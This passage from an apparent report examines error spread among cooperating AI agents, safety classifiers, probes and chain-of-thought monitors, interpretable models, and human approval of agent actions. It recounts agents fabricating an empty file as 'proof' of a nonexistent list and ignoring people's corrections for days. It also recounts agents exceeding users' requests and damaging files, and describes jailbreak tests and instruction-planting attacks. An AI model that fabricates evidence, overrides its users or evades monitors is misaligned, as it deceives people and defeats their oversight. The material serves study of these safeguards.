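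A form does not ensure that its values are true. If the summarising agent wrongly enters "normal" for kidney function, the dosing agent will proceed. Requiring every field to be filled may encourage a model to invent a value, so the form should allow "unknown" and the process should stop when that answer appears. Designers also have to anticipate which facts will matter. The same field can mean different things to different organisations. For example, a supplier's agent might take "deadline" as the day goods leave the warehouse, while the buyer's agent takes it as the day they arrive.

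### Checks between steps and saved states

A check between steps can catch some wrong values that a form lets through. Reid and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for format and range, or a separate model that flags implausible outputs. They also recommend checking the whole result against the user's original request at the end, because it may not meet that request even if every agent did its own part correctly.

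In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where structured figures are easier to verify. Overall, these teams completed about the same share of tasks as a single agent, probably because checking and discussion used up time and computing they needed for the tasks.

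Saved states limit how much work a team of agents has to repeat. Xing and Lin propose that agents compare each step with earlier decisions, retry the step if there is a conflict, and return to a previous safe state after a failure. They report no tests of this, but a simple calculation with invented figures shows when it could be worthwhile.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of error, and checks catch every error. A team that checks only at the end, and starts over if it finds an error, gets all ten steps right 60% of the time and carries out 16.7 steps on average. A team that checks and saves after each step repeats only the faulty ones, so it averages about 10.5 steps, but it also needs 10.5 checks instead of 1.7. Checking every step takes less total work if a check takes less than about 70% of the work of a step. A format check takes far less than that,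 but having a second model redo the whole step may take more.

Real checks miss errors, and then the team may not know which saved state is sound. If the summary omits the kidney result at step two and somebody notices the omission at step eight, going back to step seven restores the same mistake. To find a sound state, the team needs a record of where each fact entered.

Checks at each boundary can miss a fault that is visible only across several parts of a system. Xing and Lin therefore want shared monitoring across components and warn that rigid boundaries between modules can hide how they depend on one another. A hospital that separates its agents would still need someone who can see the whole chain.

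### Different models, similar mistakes

A checking agent that runs on another company's model may still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues describe a study in which Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models from public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would have agreed about 33% of the time.

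The figure applies only to cases in which both models are wrong, and does not measure how common those cases are. Assuming that doses behave like the benchmark questions, if the hospital asked two models for a dose and called a pharmacist whenever they disagreed, it would detect only about 40% of the cases in which both were wrong. It would detect every case in which just one was wrong, so a second model can still be worthwhile.

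Agents can also become more alike as they talk. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that leading models shift towards the majority view even when it is wrong, perhaps because developers train them to be agreeable. A vote after a long discussion may therefore contain less independent information than a vote before it. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, varying the order in which agents speak, keeping the shared history short and assigning one agent to argue the opposite case. These measures cost much less than adding a second supplier, though a dissenting agent can persuade a group to abandon a correct answer.

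Mixing models can also lower performance. Among 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than comparable teams using only the stronger model. The decentralised ones scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The hospital might therefore accept a weaker model as a checker if it missed different errors, but would have reason not to put one in charge of the whole process.

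An incident in the AI Village shows that an error can spread even among agents that run on different models. The Village is a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real.

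The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had searched for more than eight hours when a person stepped in to end the search.

This is one episode without a comparison group, so it cannot show how often mixed teams stop an error that identical agents would have accepted. It shows why diversity is an incomplete defence. Using different models can reduce common-cause failure, but the agents in the Village were still tightly coupled through their shared files and stored memories. Labelling each file with its creator and source might have helped distinguish an empty file made by an agent from a real export, provided the agents gave the label more weight than the file's name.

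### Controls at three levels of governance

Who can apply these measures depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort controls into four kinds. Preventive controls interrupt the path to a failure, and recovery controls detect a failure and limit the damage. Assurance controls test whether the other controls work, and foundational controls provide the logs and identity records that the rest depend on. The table lists the controls most relevant to errors that spread between agents, at each of Reid and colleagues' three levels of governance.

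| Level | Who can act | Controls | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Structured handoffs, explicit roles, varied models, checks between steps, rollback, tests of the whole team | Tests are expensive, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system | Common definitions and message formats, joint tests, labels that trace data to its origin, shared incident reports, cooling-off periods | No participant can inspect the others' agents or reverse a completed deal alone |
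| Open networks | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action for the rest | Distrust of unknown agents and tools, limits on actions and spending, signed tools | Nobody has the authority to set rules for everyone |

They present their controls as options and let each organisation weigh the cost against the possible harm. For example, an agent that sorts meeting notes may need only a form and a log.

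Even a single organisation has to test its agents together as well as individually. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and introducing faults, such as a corrupted output, a delayed reply or contradictory results from two tools. The hospital could delete a kidney result from a test patient's summary and check which agent, if any, detects the omission.

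Delegation requires another control. An agent without permission for an action can ask one that has it, and the second may comply because it assumes the request was approved. Reid and colleagues propose narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates and checking that authority again at each important action. In one of their examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Rechecking slightly delays each action, but here it would have prevented a deal that the buyer could not cancel alone.

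Links between organisations multiply faster than anyone can track them. Agreements can require common formats and joint tests, and the operator of a shared market can add delays or circuit breakers. On open networks, an organisation has to assume that what its agents read may be false or hostile. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, but the count doesn't include how many agents obeyed.

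Tools are another shared source of error. Reid and colleagues cite work from Britain's AI Security Institute showing that, among tools developers publish for agents to use, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a few coding models write most of these tools, many seemingly unrelated tools could have the same bug. A publisher's signature shows where a tool came from but not whether it works correctly. An organisation can vary the models behind its own agents, but it cannot find out which models external agents and tools depend on unless their operators disclose it.

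## Tests of monitors and of more interpretable models

An organisation that cannot see how an AI system reaches its outputs can monitor the system or replace it with a model whose workings people can read. Monitoring can be used on the most capable models, but it leaves them as opaque as before. Using a readable model removes some of the opacity, but so far this has been possible only for certain kinds of task or with a very large amount of computing.

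### Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

A classifier sorts items into categories, in this case harmful and harmless text. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The constitution permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example conversations on both kinds of topic, and the developers train smaller language models to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

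The first version used two classifiers. One screened the user's input, and the other estimated, after every token of the model's reply, whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the reply off. It could not withdraw text the user had already read, so detecting harm early was more useful.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, none of which had been used in training. The system refused more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

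Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless queries than the later version did, so the resistance to human attackers and the low refusal rate were found in different systems.

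The trial also exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The flag was of little use, as was Knight Capital's $2 million limit, because neither had a working connection to what it was meant to stop.

Some harmful exchanges look harmless if a classifier reads the question and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a classifier that reads each reply together with the question. It let fewer attacks through but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for cheaper designs. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

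| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it added roughly 1% to computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and had a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's. That comparison uses the original system's 0.38% refusal rate from 2025. In the newer study's own measurements, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is only about a third, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

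The failure counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the oldest design's measured rate. The saving in computing is much larger and does not depend on a few events.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

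p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from examples, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds very little work. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

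Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not end a reply. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, it did almost as well as a separate classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and classifier together did better than either alone or two separate classifiers together. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits the earlier calculation of redundancy, in which an additional check helped only if its misses differed from those of the others.

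Google DeepMind tested probes on a harder problem, recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same prompts:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | Best-tested linear design | Selected probe |
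|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

The linear design averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe looks for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitor and made about as many errors overall, though it missed nearly twice as many of the attacks that built up over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues had trained both probes only on shorter material because training on very long prompts raised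 the cost 22-fold. A probe that does well in testing can therefore still fail when people start to use the system differently.

These rates come from test sets that the team assembled, some of them synthetic, so error rates on live traffic may differ. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in Gemini.

Probes are less useful against false statements. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that in models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected such errors at least as well as a probe. Attempts to correct the errors by adjusting the activations failed in all seven models. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could raise a flag before the model wrote its first word. In the hospital, the system could then send a case to a pharmacist before the dosing agent had proposed anything. But a hospital that rents its model usually has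 no access to the activations and would need the supplier to run the probe.

### Review of written reasoning

A second model can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts, and flag anything suspicious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls this chain-of-thought monitoring. The reasoning can contain evidence that is missing from the answer or action. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers several times, and finds that monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answer. In several examples from one small model, the reasoning openly mentioned a cue in the prompt that had influenced the answer, but the answer did not mention it.

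Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model needs written reasoning to carry out the harmful action and writes it in a form the monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes these conditions from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A text can omit most of what happened inside the model and still contain the sentence a monitor needs. It can also read like a careful argument but have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

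*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) measures monitorability by multiplying the share of problem cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable in this respect than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

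### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an AI system takes 100,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. In general, if a share h of actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

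hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

On a test set in which half the actions were harmful, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Its monitorability score would be 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, in both cases. A buyer who sees only test results may therefore expect far fewer false alarms than the monitor will produce in use.

At the pharmacist's pace of 12 reviews an hour, checking 1,009 alarms would take 84 hours, and people who see almost only false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. A second check can reduce the number of alarms before people review them. Suppose this check costs 100 times as much per action as the first, confirms 95% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. The table also includes a more sensitive first check, which catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones.

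| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, on average | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Cost (one first check = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 100,000 |
| First check, then second | 8.6 | 10 | 46% | 201,000 |
| More sensitive first check, then second | 9.4 | 55 | 15% | 651,000 |

Running the second check on every action would cost 10 million. Adding the second check to the ordinary first check leaves fewer than 20 alarms, which a pharmacist could review in about an hour and a half, but it also dismisses some true alarms. The more sensitive first check more than offsets that loss, but it costs about three times as much and produces more false alarms.

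These results assume that the second check uses better evidence than the first. If both checks react to the same misleading feature, such as any mention of a strong painkiller, the second might confirm half of the false alarms, and 500 would remain. Each flagged action also has to wait for the second check, or the harm may happen before the result arrives.

Anthropic's final system works in this way. Its probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%. That is about 5,500 closer checks and 50 refusals per 100,000 exchanges. The refusal rate is not enough to work out how many of the 50 were wrong, because that depends on how many people were really asking for help with weapons.

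Kramár and colleagues use the second check, a language model, only when their probe's result is uncertain. The probe alone classifies the clear cases at both ends. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case.

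### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

A monitor can itself be hard to understand, especially if it is another language model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight. Developers can instead use a model simple enough for people to follow.

Many researchers try to explain an opaque model by training a second, simpler one to imitate it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation matches the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

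An imitation that matches a model's outputs may still misrepresent how the model works. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Even if she is right about how the program works, its results could still be unfair, because a program can disadvantage a group through information that correlates with race.

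In the hospital, an explanation program might report that the dosing model lowered a dose because the patient was over 75, when the model was responding to kidney results, which tend to worsen with age. Staff would probably believe the false explanation because older patients often do get lower doses, and it would mislead them about a young patient with kidney disease. They could test the explanation by changing only the age in an invented patient's record. If the dose stays the same, age was not the reason in that case.

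A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but does not show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map might think that it explained the classification.

Rudin also worries about errors by the people who use opaque models. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Judges may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, an omission they could see at once in a transparent model.

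She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for such decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would make opaque models rare in high-stakes decisions. The rule would be hard to meet, because a failed search for an interpretable model does not prove that none exists. Regulators would also have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as "similarly accurate".

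### Whether simple models match opaque ones on tabular data

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for tabular data with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. She reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Because her team could interpret the results, they found and corrected faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

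Other evidence supports the weaker claim that the loss of accuracy is often small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. A loss of that size may be unimportant when recommending a film but important when setting a drug dose.

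Newer interpretable methods do better than the simple models of that time. A generalised additive model adds up a separate effect for each input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

People can inspect each effect as a curve. The hospital could see how much the recommended dose falls as kidney function declines, and a doctor could object if the curve looked wrong. Some versions, such as explainable boosting machines, also include terms for pairs of inputs, which matter if two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), these machines perform competitively on tabular data.

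*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that additive models can compete with neural networks on tabular data, particularly with small datasets, but that they do worse where the result depends on many inputs acting together. It also notes that boosted decision trees, which are harder to read than a single tree, generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data. An additive model that matches a neural network may therefore still perform worse than the best opaque model.

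*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly look for the sparsest structure took significantly longer to train. The study ranks interpretable methods against one another, so it does not show whether the best of them match opaque ones.

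A readable model can still mislead people. If age and kidney function are correlated in the hospital's records, two additive models may make almost the same predictions while one attributes most of the effect to age and the other to kidney function. Each model's curves describe that model correctly, but at most one set can be right about the patients. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) therefore urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

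Rudin's argument applies to only part of the hospital's chain. A readable model could replace the dosing agent, because calculating a dose from weight, age and laboratory values is a tabular problem. To summarise free text, which is not tabular, the hospital would still need an opaque language model with monitors around it.

### Language models built to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make language models themselves easier to interpret. In an ordinary model, nearly every internal unit connects to very many others, which makes it hard to trace how the model produces a word. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most connection weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, they then searched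 for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable ability. The circuit for closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark had 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

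Gao and colleagues checked such descriptions by experiment. The model could still do the task when they switched off everything outside a circuit by fixing it at its average value, but performance collapsed when they switched off only the circuit. Their description of how the model counts nested brackets passed a much harder test than sounding plausible, because it correctly predicted a new failure. The model averages its count over the whole text, so it should make mistakes when a list is very long, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

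The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, for both training and use. Each of the three circuits that the team interpreted by hand also took about a day of a researcher's time. The team considers it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says training takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, and that it remains hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a 2026 design by Drori that joins a sparse core to an ordinary output stage and recovers more of the lost ability than a fully sparse model.

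Gao and colleagues suggest a way to use sparse models that would take less compute. Developers could train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at each layer, to cover only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception. In early trials on two coding tasks, changing one readable unit in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, though the effect was weaker in one task.

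## Studies of human approval and intervention

Many monitors refer doubtful cases to a person, and the most common proposal for adding slack to an AI deployment is to have someone approve the system's actions or stand ready to intervene. Both arrangements work only if that person has enough time and information to notice a mistake.

### Three kinds of oversight and the time each needs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. These roles correspond roughly to prior approval, supervision and later review.

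An action that needs approval is held up until a person decides, so the process must be able to wait. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide on an agent's request, depending on what the prompt showed. At that pace, 100 requests would occupy someone for 27 to 64 minutes.

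Under supervision, the system continues unless someone stops it. To prevent irreversible harm, the person must notice the first visible sign of trouble, understand it and act early enough for the system to stop in time. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in the Tempe crash, while at Knight Capital the unwanted positions passed their limit within about a second. A stop control, which EU law will require for high-risk systems, does little to shorten the time a person needs to notice and understand the problem.

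Reviewers who check decisions afterwards have to find an error before its effects become permanent or it recurs. A week might be soon enough for a wrong entry in a hospital's stock list. Once a patient has swallowed a drug, review can protect only later patients. The hospital's cabinet unlocks as soon as the pharmacist approves a dose, so no one can supervise that last step without a hold that delays the unlocking.

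### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The pharmacist in the hospital example makes both errors by accepting the wrong dose and missing the kidney problem, which is not mentioned on the screen.

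Researchers observed the bias in flight crews in the 1990s, and more recent experiments have tested doctors for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

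In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during some of the consultations and ran in the background without showing the doctor anything during the rest.

| Participants | Measure | Comparison | With wrong advice |
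|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% with right advice | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% with right advice | 45.5% |
| 44 physicians in Pakistan | Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% with right advice | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |
| 13 family doctors in Spain | Gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis | 38.8% with advice hidden | 55.8% |

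The first three comparisons are between wrong advice and right advice, so part of each gap is the loss of useful help. The Spanish comparison is fairer because it includes the mistakes doctors make by themselves, but its result is the least certain, since a 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study of this size. The same assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%, though the assistant's maker took part in the study. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

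The effect was much smaller among pathologists who made their own estimate first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 560 assessments, experts changed their minds after seeing AI advice 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. The 38 changes for the worse give an automation bias rate of about 7%, although the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make changes for the worse more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

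*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

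In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The trial included no planted errors, so it is weaker evidence on whether the specialists would have caught one.

### How users of deployed agents approve and interrupt

Most of the public data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose default settings used to require approval for most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

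Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to supervising the agent. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions are also often unrelated to safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

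The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen that long, so supervising long turns depends partly on the agent stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the tool uses and tended to label some as having human involvement when there was none, so both figures are probably too high.

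By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop checking them closely. The approval rate does not prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, which suggests that they engage with some decisions. However, people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

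Approval fatigue also appears in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cannot show how often careful review prevented damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

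### Tests with planted dangers

Planting a dangerous request tests more directly whether people read what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

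An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. People refused only six of the 116 that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943. As in the earlier calculation of redundancy, a second safeguard adds little if it misses most of what the first one misses.

These results favour the product that Anthropic was making its default, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The automatic check also does worse on less obvious dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

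People without a software background also approve many agent actions that they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Participants asked to approve each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. With an automatic reviewer, about 46% went through.

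A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. About 60% of the excessive actions in this group went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of those 148 actions. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

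### Green's and Elish's objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because the agency and the supplier can point to the human reviewer instead of correcting the system or justifying its use. Green proposes requiring agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that case to public review.

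Suppose the hospital learns that its summarising agent sometimes omits test results. It might keep the agent because a pharmacist approves every dose, but the pharmacist sees the same defective summary and so may not catch the omission. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. This makes the pharmacist even less likely to open the original notes.

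A pharmacist whose name is on an approval can be blamed if the patient dies. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the operator protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure largely beyond the operator's control. Three Mile Island is one of her cases. Perrow complained that investigators who blame the operator and look no further may also leave the cause in place.

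The evidence for human oversight is more favourable where decisions are slow, reversible and easy to check, and neither argument shows that oversight is always useless. A reviewer with time can look for other evidence, a reversible mistake can still be corrected, and people correct more errors when checking is easy. Software meets these conditions better than most work, because programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version. Anthropic warns that the shift to supervision may be slower in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

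Giving reviewers more time is not enough to make their oversight effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky, who have more time than a busy pharmacist. The judges adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back towards their old practice. A reviewer who overrules a tool may be correcting an error or discarding good advice, and only a check against outcomes can distinguish the two.

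A dose cannot be reversed, but the direct feed of test results suggested earlier would make it easier to check. That would weaken Green's objection if the hospital also measured how often pharmacists noticed a dose that conflicted with the results.

### Remedies and their costs

Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that it will probably not be practical for a person to approve everything done by agents that trade or make payments. She said more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, so a regulator's agreement makes the argument somewhat more credible, though Breeden gave no measurements.

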